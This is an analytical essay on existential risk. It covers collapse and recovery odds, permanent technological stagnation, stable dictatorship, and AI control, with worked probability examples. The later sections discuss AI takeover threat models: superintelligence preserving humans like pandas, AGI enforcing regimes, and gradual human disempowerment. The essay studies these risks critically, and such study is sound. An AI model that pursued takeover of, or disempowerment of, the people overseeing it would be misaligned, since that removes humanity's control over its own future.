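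If the chance of a collapse is c per year and the dangerous period lasts N years, the chance of getting through it is (1 − c)^N. The essay's shortest estimate for N is 120 years from the first atomic bombs in 1945, which leaves about 40. With a 0.1% annual risk, our civilisation has a 0.999^40, or 96%, chance of getting through. A rebuilt civilisation would face the whole period from the start. If scarcity makes its development four times slower, it needs 480 years and has a 62% chance. If development is sixteen times slower, it needs 1,920 years and has a 15% chance.

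Dividing the rebuilt civilisation's chance by ours gives a value for q. The following losses assume that recovery is 95% likely, the low end of MacAskill's first estimate, that unrecovered survivors keep nothing (s = 0), and that the rebuilt civilisation gets only one attempt:

| Speed of the second attempt | Loss at 0.1% annual risk | Loss at 0.3% annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the first | 12% | 25% |
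| 1.4 times slower | 17% | 36% |
| 4 times slower | 39% | 75% |
| 16 times slower | 86% | Over 99% |

So even someone who shares MacAskill's confidence in recovery could count a collapse as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, and in the worst case at the 90% threshold. This result depends on the size of the slowdown, which the essay says is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten, and on the assumption that a slower civilisation runs the same risk every year. But scarcity might also reduce that risk, since bombs would be harder to build in a world short of uranium. A commenter on the essay suggested that a society with fewer non-renewable resources might have to become more sustainable to grow, which could make it safer.

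According to the essay, its argument is irrelevant if highly capable AI arrives within about a decade and then either kills everyone or solves all of humanity's other problems. In that case, the danger to our civilisation would come mostly from AI, and a collapse before AI arrived would remove whatever chance we had of handling it well. A rebuilt civilisation might handle it better or worse than ours, depending partly on its values.

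### Whether a rebuilt civilisation would have better values

Rozendal suggests looking for turning points in history. A second attempt might do better if humanity clearly took a wrong turn somewhere, or worse if it clearly took a right turn that it might have missed. Rozendal cannot identify any clear examples of either. The outcome also depends on whether culture tends to develop in a particular direction. If societies generally become more cooperative as they grow, a rebuilt one would probably resemble ours, but otherwise we cannot predict how it would turn out. Rozendal concludes that we should not expect a recovered civilisation to be significantly better or worse than ours.

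Rozendal is more pessimistic about disasters that disrupt the world without causing a collapse. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has suggested that such a disaster could reverse social progress, weaken the regulation of dangerous technology, give authoritarian regimes an opening and set states against each other. Rozendal adds that disruption makes the future more random, which is bad on average if there are more ways for the world to get worse than to get better.

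These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. A collapse is a much bigger shock than a disruption, so if randomness makes the future worse on average, a collapse should make it worse too. One could reply that after several thousand years the effects of the shock have faded and ordinary cultural development has taken over, but this reply works better for a slow recovery than for a fast one. Rodriguez's faster estimates assume that many present institutions and values survive, in which case the damage Beckstead describes might survive too.

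In the formula, worse values lower q. If a rebuilt civilisation is as likely as ours to settle space but creates only 80% as much value there, and recovery is 95% likely, the loss is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%. Better values would raise q and could turn the loss into a gain. If the rebuilt civilisation instead creates 20% more value than ours would, the loss is 1 − 0.95 × 1.2 = −14%, so the expected value of the long-term future rises, though the formula leaves out the deaths in the collapse.

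### Extinction after a collapse

A collapse can also raise the risk of extinction long after survivors have learned to feed themselves, because humanity has fewer people and tools to cope with a second disaster until it recovers. The added risk depends on how long recovery is delayed. At a natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, a delay of 3,700 years adds about 0.4% to the risk, and a delay of 100,000 years adds about 11%.

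Those figures rest on the assumption that a weakened humanity is no more vulnerable than its ancestors were. This is reasonable for natural threats, because the genus *Homo* has lived without industry for almost all of its history. It may be too optimistic for threats that civilisation leaves behind, such as a damaged climate or an engineered virus. However, Rodriguez points out that scattered groups are less likely to all suffer the same misfortune.

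In the very long run, a society without industry also loses the chance to protect its planet. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (2022) argues that industrial civilisation may be necessary to save life on Earth from a premature end, and that people who value the biosphere for its own sake therefore have strong reason to prevent a permanent collapse, provided no other species could save it. On this view, the farming society's lack of industry is bad for reasons unrelated to the farmers' own welfare. Even someone who would welcome the end of industry for the sake of wild nature might have to count its permanent loss as a disaster.

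### Whether "unrecoverable" marks a real category

If recovery is a matter of probability, it is unclear what counts as an "unrecoverable" collapse. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, published by the forum user Arepo in October 2022, argues that there is little reason to separate unrecoverable states from recoverable ones. On Arepo's view, every setback changes the probability that humanity ends early, even the 2008 financial crisis, which nobody calls an existential catastrophe.

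Arepo adds that on some assumptions our chance of a very long future is already low, so by a probabilistic standard we might be in an unrecoverable state now. It is also hard to imagine a realistic dictatorship or shortage so permanent that someone who maximises expected value would give up on the distant future. And since disasters differ in how likely and how preventable they are, anyone setting priorities has to estimate expected value anyway.

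The argument succeeds against a definition that requires recovery to be impossible. Hardly any collapse with survivors would meet that condition, and the few that did would be hard to recognise. The argument is weaker against a definition that sets a threshold for the loss. If the financial crisis reduced the future's expected value by 0.01% and a severe collapse would reduce it by 60%, both losses are on the same scale, but the second is 6,000 times as large. Distinguishing between them can be useful even if the threshold is inexact, just as it is useful to distinguish hills from mountains.

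A threshold also deals with the worry that we may already be in an unrecoverable state. On Greaves's test, an event is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of whatever value remains, so poor prospects alone are not enough.

The line between recoverable and unrecoverable collapses may even be fairly sharp. If a society needs one particular thing to rebuild, such as a climate in which grain grows, losing it could reduce the chance of recovery from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Arepo's argument shows that the odds *can* change by any amount, but not that real disasters change them by every amount equally often. If there are several partial substitutes, as charcoal and surface coal are for deep coal, the drop will be more gradual. We need research on crops, fuels and climate to learn which pattern is right. Until then, estimating a collapse's chance of recovery is more informative than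 calling it unrecoverable.

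## Permanent technological stagnation

A collapse kills people and destroys what they built, so everyone agrees that it is a disaster, whether or not it is an existential one. Nothing like that happens on the plateau. Ten billion people live well for a billion years, and the only thing that goes wrong is that their technology stops improving. Bostrom still counts this kind of stagnation, which he calls "plateauing", as an existential catastrophe, for reasons that come down to three premises:

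- Mature technology could produce far more value than today's technology.
- A permanent halt means that humanity never gets mature technology.
- Losing most of the value that humanity could have had is about as bad as extinction.

How much more value mature technology could produce depends on the benchmark and on whether value keeps growing with the number of good lives. Bostrom adds that a civilisation that uses its resources inefficiently loses some value every year, and that these losses become enormous over an astronomically long future.

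Continued technological progress is a gamble, because people may destroy themselves with the technology they develop. If a mature civilisation would be worth ten times as much as permanent stagnation, and humanity has a 10% chance of reaching it and otherwise dies out, then continuing and stopping have the same expected value (0.1 × 10 = 1). If the mature civilisation would instead be worth 10^15 times as much, as on Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans in space, stopping gives up almost all the expected value even at those odds.

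The second premise depends on something holding people back forever. Over ten million centuries, even a tiny chance per century of restarting research makes a restart almost certain, just as it does for the farming society. Bostrom thinks the speed of modern change makes a plateau seem less imminent, but a stable world regime like the one in his 2002 paper might still block new technology. The halt might also be partial. Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology could itself be an existential catastrophe. But if progress stopped because nothing useful was left to invent, humanity would have reached technological maturity and would lose nothing by stopping.

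Bostrom describes stagnation and extinction as "of comparable seriousness", but this is true only of the proportion of possible future lives that each would lose. Extinction would also lose the plateau's 10^17 lives, which are nearly a million times as many as all the human lives so far. Suppose humanity could trade the plateau for a one in a million chance of settling space, with immediate extinction if the gamble fails. If only the expected number of lives matters, the gamble is a billion times better than the plateau. Many people would still refuse it. They must either distrust expected value at such long odds or think that the plateau is much better than extinction, in which case they have less reason to put the two in the same class.

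### The uneducated child

Ord thinks that locking in the present state of the world could be an existential catastrophe. His example, which Convergence Analysis quotes from *The Precipice*, is "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress". He admits that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it falls far short of the best. He answers by comparing this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the choice may lock in terrible results for the rest of its life.

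The comparison answers the simple objection that the plateau cannot be a catastrophe because nobody becomes worse off than before. The child doesn't become worse off either, yet we judge the parents' choice by the life the child could have had. Ord's example also resembles relinquishment in that some people make a decision and others, who had no say in it, lose out.

The comparison with an uneducated child works less well as a guide to who has been harmed. The child grows up to have a worse life than they would have had with schooling. But most people on the plateau would never have existed if progress had continued, because different choices lead to different children being conceived. Someone born three thousand years after the halt therefore cannot complain that progress would have given them a better life. The people who would have lived around other stars cannot complain either, since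 they never exist. On a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, it is hard to find anyone in either group who has lost anything.

The child's life also goes badly by ordinary standards, whereas people on the plateau have schools, hospitals and good lives. A closer analogy would be parents who give their daughter a happy life and a decent education but prevent her from becoming the great scientist she could have been. That is a loss, and perhaps a serious wrong, but few people would call it a catastrophe. We also know roughly what education does for a child because we can look at other children, but we have no other civilisation to compare with ours, so we can only estimate what humanity is missing.

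One way to repair the comparison is to treat humanity as the child. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves some loyalty. Humanity exists in both futures, so it can do worse in one than in the other. But Adams's project includes a more just society, the arts, cultural traditions, the lives of people's grandchildren and "potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge". Much of this could continue on the plateau for a billion years. Adams's view gives a reason to regret the halt, but not obviously a reason to put it in the same category as the end of the project.

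Even on a person-affecting view, permanent stagnation can be bad for the people who live through it, though only in the way that the present world is bad for people with incurable diseases. In a stable population of ten billion with an average lifespan of eighty years, about 125 million people die every year, many from diseases that further research might have cured. Someone who dies at eighty of such a disease would have been better off if research had resumed when they were twenty and produced a cure in time.

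### Whether a missed gain can be a catastrophe

A catastrophe is normally an event, whereas permanent technological stagnation is a failure to progress. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition compares humanity's future with the most optimistic one it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find this unnatural because people think more easily about events than non-events. If life could have arisen on some planet but never did, it is clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur than that a catastrophe lasted for billions of years.

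Greaves applies the same reasoning to space settlement. Because founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event and never founding one would not, space settlement could count as an existential eucatastrophe without its absence counting as an existential catastrophe. Greaves adds that an event that made settlement far less likely could still be an existential catastrophe.

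This reply covers Ord's relinquishment, which is something people do. Suppose that every government signs a treaty against new technology and sets up an enforcement system that nobody can dismantle. Nobody dies on the day of the signing, but it is an event, and it lowers the expected value of the future. How far it does so depends on humanity's earlier prospects. Let a mature civilisation be worth 100 plateaus, and assume that humanity would otherwise have stayed on the plateau anyway:

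| Chance of maturity before the treaty | Expected value before, in plateaus | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 98% |
| 10% | 10.9 | 91% |
| 1% | 1.99 | Just under 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 9% |

These results fit quite well with the intuition that missing a likely gain is a catastrophe, while missing an unlikely one is a disappointment. They no longer fit if the benchmark is the settlement of space, because even a very small chance of that makes up most of the expected value, as in the earlier example.

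A plateau without a treaty is harder to classify. Progress might end gradually, with no clear end date, as birth rates fall, discoveries become more expensive and funders lose interest. If expected value fell by 1% a year, no single year's loss would come close to either of Greaves's thresholds, but about 90% of the value would be gone after 230 years. One could treat the whole decline as a single long event. The version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances avoids the issue because it compares expected value at two dates, so we can say that an existential catastrophe occurred between 2100 and 2330 without identifying a cause.

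Convergence Analysis also counts slow and inconspicuous losses as existential catastrophes, and mentions plateauing as an example. This seems right for setting priorities, because two worlds that end up on the same plateau have lost the same future, even if one stopped by formal agreement and the other stagnated gradually. But the further the term moves from sudden events, the less "catastrophe" conveys to anyone who hasn't read the definition.

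### Delay and permanence

A temporary halt in technological progress is only a delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost through delay, using the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. If each star could power 10^25 simulated human minds, the supercluster could support 10^38 of them at once, so each century of delay would lose about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 per second. A more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

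Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, even though these figures seem to make faster progress the most urgent cause in the world. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today could cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a simple version of the reasoning, a settled future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate, so each year of delay removes a billionth of the total and ten million years remove 1%.

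| Length of the halt | Share of a billion-year future lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% |
| 10 million years | 1% |
| 500 million years | 50% |
| Permanent | Nearly all |

So for a total utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom's 2013 paper calls even a delay of several million years "brief". The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the cost of expanding into space late, but an EA Forum topic page, *Astronomical waste*, notes that writers often use it for the cost of never expanding. The page proposes keeping the original meaning.

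The same arithmetic explains why a pause that people can end is not a plateau, even if it lasts for centuries. Suppose a hundred-year pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent. The expected loss is about 1% of the future's value, and only about a hundred-thousandth of that loss comes from the hundred years of delay. By this reckoning, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces other existential risks by more than one percentage point. If the pause were 95% likely to become permanent, starting it could be an existential catastrophe.

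People may fail to end a pause on advanced AI even when the law allows them to. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how a temporary halt might continue indefinitely without anyone choosing to make it permanent. One mechanism is procrastination, like that of a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. A pause could also persist without procrastination. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over when the pause ends.

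### Stagnation as a source of danger

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill fears stagnation for a different reason. Falling birth rates may slow technological progress, which would leave humanity less able to deal with existential risks and prolong the period when those risks are high. On this argument, the catastrophe is the extinction or collapse that may follow, and stagnation is one of its causes. Bostrom's 2013 paper illustrates the danger with a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could stay up longer by burning just enough fuel to hover, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. Its best chance is to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

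A stagnant civilisation avoids transition risk, the danger involved in developing new technology, but it still faces state risk, the danger each year from technology it already has, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose state risk is 0.1% a year. A stagnant civilisation faces it for ever, while an advancing one faces it for a century and then takes a single 10% risk to develop technology that makes it safe for good. The advancing civilisation has an 81% chance (0.999^100 × 0.9) of lasting indefinitely. For about two centuries the stagnant civilisation has at least as good a chance of still existing, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is only 37%, and of lasting ten thousand about one in 22,000.

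This argument assumes that the advancing civilisation eventually becomes safe. Bostrom gives three reasons to expect this of a mature civilisation: no local disaster could destroy all its space colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and it would be much better at foreseeing threats. But he also gives a reason to doubt that a civilisation would survive long enough to mature. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology so destructive and so easy to make that civilisation cannot survive its discovery. A civilisation that stagnated before discovering such a technology would avoid this risk.

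Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, they argue, further development can reduce risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that permanent stagnation can reduce transition risk by avoiding dangerous experiments. Faster growth can also raise transition risk, if running experiments at twice the speed more than doubles the danger at any moment. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest growth rate in their model remains above zero.

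In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to pay for safety, so that even a short period of stagnation could substantially shorten its future. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, according to an online *Summary* of his argument, that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, the model gives little reason to expect these risks to fall as society gets richer. This is a serious objection to the claim that wealth will bring safety, but it weakens less the simpler point that a civilisation which already has dangerous weapons does not become safe by stagnating.

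MacAskill's argument gives people who limit existential catastrophe to extinction a reason to fear stagnation. The plateau in the test case still isn't an existential catastrophe on their definition, because its ten billion people survive for a billion years. A real plateau might be much shorter. At a risk of 0.1% a year, half of all stagnant civilisations would be gone within 700 years. If people made it safe to stop, for instance by abolishing nuclear weapons and building excellent defences against pandemics before giving up on further progress, MacAskill's worry would largely disappear, but Bostrom's would be as strong as before.

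### Never building superintelligence

Superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, is the technology people most often propose giving up. Bostrom argues in a 2026 paper that for people alive now, never building it would be worse than accepting a large risk. He assumes that they have an average of about 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence could keep death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom's later models add the options of waiting for safety research and pausing before full deployment. In these models, the best choice is often to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years.

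These results come from counting only people who already exist. In 2003, *Astronomical Waste* advised total utilitarians always to choose safety over speed, but advised people with a person-affecting view to balance the two, since those now alive benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. The 2026 paper does not show that a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe, because the lives it counts would be over within about a century, whatever happened to humanity later. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal standpoint too, but left this for future work that "might never get done".

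One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to cite the paper as vague support for acceleration, even though it explicitly does not advocate any particular policy. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible overall view, but that he would not argue it is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

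Not every proposed ban would create a plateau. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, call for a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want humanity to build it eventually, after a very long delay. A civilisation that knew how to build superintelligence safely and chose not to might count as technologically mature, because maturity requires only the ability to build such technology. A ban on research, which Yudkowsky and Soares also want, would keep humanity from gaining that ability for as long as the ban lasted.

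Bostrom worries that such a ban would not end. A leading AI company that pauses on its own has to resume work when a rival catches up, but under a tightly enforced global ban, no rival could continue the work. The body enforcing the ban might also become oppressive. Bostrom had already warned in 2013 that monitoring everyone on Earth to keep dangerous inventions out of their hands could itself lead to permanent stagnation under a totalitarian regime.

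## Survival under permanent dictatorship or AI control

If a world body permanently banned new technology, people might live long and comfortable lives, but they could not change the policy. Objecting to that lack of control is different from objecting that life is bad. Both objections apply to the dictatorship, but only the first applies to the humans preserved in comfort under AI systems.

Losing control could matter for several reasons. If people's comfort depends on someone else's goodwill, they can lose that comfort when the goodwill ends. Whoever holds power may also do less good with the world's resources than free people would have. Finally, some people value self-government for its own sake and would consider a society worse off without it, even under a perfect ruler.

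### Why dictatorships have ended so far

*The totalitarian threat*, a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, considers whether a totalitarian world order could last. In extracts on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Hitler's Reich lost a world war and ended in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan argues that totalitarian rule probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if it is short-lived by nature, but that it is one of the most important if these regimes ended early by luck and future rulers can learn from their mistakes.

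Caplan's explanation centres on succession. A regime lasts only if its next leaders believe in it as firmly as the last ones did. But while freer countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn about them, which demoralises those leaders, or fall dangerously behind. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and any movement towards world government, which would remove the outside examples.

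*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists technologies that might make a dictatorship permanent, including better surveillance, methods of engineering people's behaviour, and treatments that keep a leader alive for much longer. It also includes lie detection, which a regime could use to keep anyone who was not a true believer out of office. Some technologies also help the opposition, such as the internet and encrypted messages, which Ord mentions in a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, though he sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control.

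How long a dictatorship lasts depends heavily on succession, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a world regime changes leaders every forty years, and each change carries a 10% chance of serious reform. Its chance of lasting a thousand years, or 25 successions, is 0.9^25, about 7%. If the chance of reform at each succession falls to 1%, the regime's chance of lasting rises to 78%. The dictatorship in the test case is far more stable. A regime that changed leaders this often would have only a 1% chance of falling in a billion years if the chance of reform at each succession were about one in 2.5 billion. No system that relies on choosing and training human heirs could plausibly be that reliable.

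### AI systems as enforcers

Dictators have also needed large numbers of other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have to staff their security forces with humans, who can refuse orders or let the government fall. AI systems that ran surveillance and weapons would weaken this check. They might also predict unrest and stop it before it put real pressure on the government.

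MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how AI could also solve the problem of succession. It draws on work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike a human heir, who brings new beliefs to the job, an AGI system can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and reload an original version to check that its goals have not drifted.

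A ruler would not need AGI when first taking power. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator who has secured power for only ten years uses that time to find ways of keeping it for another twenty, during which AGI arrives. Bostrom judged that humanity could endure a decade-long Nazi-style Reich, but this is less certain if the decade comes shortly before AGI.

The argument explains how a regime could keep its aims fixed, but not how it would defeat every rival. MacAskill and Assadi have in mind a global hegemon, a power that dominates the whole world. A later version of the 80,000 Hours profile describes how hard it would be to become one. The regime would first have to conquer much of the world, or gain control of a great power or a world government, and then end outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Its AI systems would also have to follow the constitution as intended.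 If they pursued other aims, the dictator would lose control along with everyone else.

MacAskill and Assadi think some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Lock-in here includes good constitutions as well as tyrannies, so this is not an estimate of how likely a permanent dictatorship is.

### Whether a permanent regime has to be cruel

The regimes that Caplan studied killed over 100 million civilians, but *The totalitarian threat* attributes only a small fraction of their brutality to the need to stay in power. Most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. A completely secure ruler would therefore have little need for terror, but might still want to remake people.

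*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the value of a world under a permanent dictator could lie anywhere between the best and the worst possible, depending on what the dictator wants. We can't assume that the dictator would improve over time. Immortal dictators might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or they might avoid learning it so that their preferences never change. If some of their subjects were minds running on computers, the regime could be even harder to escape. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could reset the simulation to a point before it began to lose control.

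Suppose a permanent regime is mild. It settles space, lets people live well, and achieves 80% of the value that free people would have achieved. This 20% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test, even though nobody will ever vote again. People who value self-government for its own sake will put the loss higher, and Greaves allows that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could also count. But to reach the 50% threshold, they would have to make the strong, though not absurd, claim that the lack of self-government removes more than three-eighths of the value that the mild regime's future would otherwise have.

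### The comparison with giant pandas

*Beyond Existential Risk* includes examples of existential catastrophes that leave survivors. In one, a superintelligent AI takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but "chooses to conserve Homo sapiens, as we have done with giant pandas". Humans protect, feed and breed pandas. The species has survived, and a panda in a good reserve may live well. But pandas have no say in how much land they get or how many of them there will be, because humans decide both.

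The comparison with pandas illustrates how a species can survive without any say over its future. It is less useful as evidence that losing that say is a catastrophe, because MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that the AI's future has almost no value. Without that stipulation, the example describes only a change in who is in charge. Pandas also never had a civilisation to lose, whereas the preserved humans could read about when their ancestors governed themselves.

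One argument that the preserved humans have suffered a catastrophe is based on how much they no longer control. Even if they are as numerous as the people on the plateau, their lives are a negligible part of what humans might have had by settling space themselves. On this argument, their comfort hardly affects whether the outcome is a catastrophe, because nearly all the value at stake lies in resources that now belong to the AI systems.

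### Losing influence without a takeover

AI systems could end up in control without seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly. The researchers argue that people underestimate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it.

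Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy largely consists of humans making things for each other. If AI systems do most of the work more cheaply, money stops going to workers, and firms that insist on human oversight lose out to firms that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues can often ignore theirs. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Governments could replace lost wages with a universal income, for example, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them for revenue.

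This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, and each might do exactly what its users ask. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This objection is fair for the early stages, when angry voters or a broken economy could still hold AI development back, but weaker later if AI systems already run the factories and the police.

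Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity. If the economy grew 10,000-fold while the human share of it fell from 100% to 0.1%, a population of constant size would be ten times as rich but control almost nothing. They compare the cultural side of this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways produce more vibrant art than ever but have little influence over the states they live in.

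The preserved humans are permanently disempowered in relative terms. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. They are less definite about culture, describing one made mostly by AI systems as "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry instead that people would be less able to correct harmful trends.

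They also give a practical reason to fear losing influence. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop supplying what humans need to survive. People without influence could do nothing about it, and the authors think extinction is a plausible result. They compare people at this stage to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

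The fear that AI systems will stop providing for humans applies to any real future that resembles the test case at first, but not to the test case itself, which stipulates that the comfort lasts. If the systems had a 1% chance per century of stopping, half of such populations would lose their support within about 7,000 years. Someone who calls relative disempowerment a catastrophe for this reason is predicting that it will become absolute.

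### What the AI systems do with everything else

From an impartial point of view, which gives no special weight to one's own species, how bad it is for AI systems to take control and preserve some humans depends mostly on the AI systems. According to Greaves, what matters on this view is that large numbers of beings, human or not, have good lives throughout the long future. The universe could therefore be very good with only a small human community in it, provided the AI systems are conscious and flourish across space. If they feel nothing and fill space with machinery that benefits nobody, the loss is close to that of extinction.

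Greaves argues in a footnote, which credits Adam Bales, that a takeover by AI without consciousness need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity dies out, provided the AI then creates many other beings with good lives. In the worst case, the AI could create beings that suffer, which would be worse than extinction.

Nobody knows which of these would happen, so whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on probabilities. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, and AI systems in control have a 30% chance of producing one and otherwise produce nothing of value. The expected value after a takeover is 30. If a future under human control were certain to be worth 100, the takeover would reduce expected value by 70%, enough for an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. But humans might also fail to flourish. If a future under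 human control would be worth only 40 on average, the reduction is 25%, and the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

These results don't make it safe to hand control to AI. The 30% figure is invented, and people have no reliable way to tell whether a machine is conscious or what it would do with a galaxy. Giving up control is also hard to undo, so a mistake could be permanent. The calculation does show that impartial people cannot decide whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe from a description of the preserved humans alone, because the test case leaves out what they most need to know about the AI.

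The impartial view also distinguishes human extinction from the end of the civilisation humans began. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that an AI revolution that killed everyone would not end "human-originating civilization", because the AI systems would carry on. Someone who wanted only to keep that civilisation going would therefore have no reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most people who fear AI would find this conclusion bizarre, which suggests that they also care about the humans or about what the successors value.

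### Concern for people alive now and their children

Many people are not impartial in this sense and care chiefly that people now alive, their children and perhaps their grandchildren live well. An outcome that preserves some humans under AI control looks much better to them than to someone who measures the loss against the settlement of space, because the children are comfortable and grow up in a culture. It matters little to them whether conscious machines flourish in distant galaxies or nothing does. If the AI systems also cured diseases and ended poverty, the arrangement might be better than the present.

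The dictatorship is a disaster on the same view, because most of the children have grim lives. But someone who cares mainly about the next few generations has little reason to distinguish a regime that lasts two centuries from one that lasts forever.

Such people can still object to AI control. Parents usually want their children to have a say in how they live, as well as enough to eat, and they may not trust a promise of comfort that nobody can enforce. These are reasons to count AI control as a serious loss or a bad gamble, but they don't obviously put a comfortable life under AI systems in the same class as everyone's death.

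### What the wording does to estimates

In surveys, AI researchers have estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The phrase covers some outcomes in which humans survive, but it isn't clear that it covers all of them. The preserved humans are permanently disempowered, but a respondent may or may not consider this "similarly" severe to extinction, depending on whether they judge it by the control those humans have lost or by the lives they lead. Two researchers with identical forecasts could therefore give different answers, and the survey results would not show why.

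Imagine a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20%. If one happens, the forecaster expects humans to survive with a probability of 80%, in line with MacAskill's higher guess in the 2026 forum discussion. Half of the futures with survivors are comfortable and half are miserable. The forecaster also thinks that in a quarter of takeovers, whatever happens to humans, the AI systems will create a future at least as good as the one humans would have made, and that in the rest they will create almost nothing of value. The answers come out as follows:

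| Outcome | Forecaster's answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 4% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves the survivors in misery | 12% |
| AI takes over and destroys most of the future's value | 15% |
| AI takes over, whatever happens to humans | 20% |

The highest answer is five times the lowest, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same throughout. A warning about "AI takeover" corresponds to the last row, so it doesn't imply any particular number of deaths. Bensinger's survey, which asked about the future's value, corresponds more closely to the third row. Anyone who combines figures from different rows, or treats the differences between them as disagreement among experts, may be measuring differences in how the questions were worded.

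MacAskill's conditional estimate avoids much of this confusion, because multiplying it by the chance of disempowerment gives the chance that humans are disempowered but survive. But it covers survival only to 2100, and a population that AI systems preserve past that year could still die out in 2200.

In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours reports this as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and thinks the true risk is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual. But Caplan's figure includes regimes that eventually fall, so at least part of the disagreement is about which event they mean. If half of the remaining regimes fell every thousand years after the first thousand, only one in 1,024 would last another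 ten thousand years, and Caplan's 5% would imply about a 0.005% chance of a regime lasting that long.

For Ord, whether a dystopia is an existential catastrophe depends less on how long it lasts than on humanity's prospects when it ends. In another passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he writes that a dystopia doesn't have to be inescapable or last for millions of years. It counts if it leaves humanity much more likely than before to fall into extinction or collapse instead of fulfilling its potential. If humanity's chances are intact when the regime ends, it was a "dark age" and not an existential catastrophe. To turn Caplan's 5% into an estimate of existential risk, a forecaster would have to say what condition the world would be in after a thousand years of totalitarian rule.

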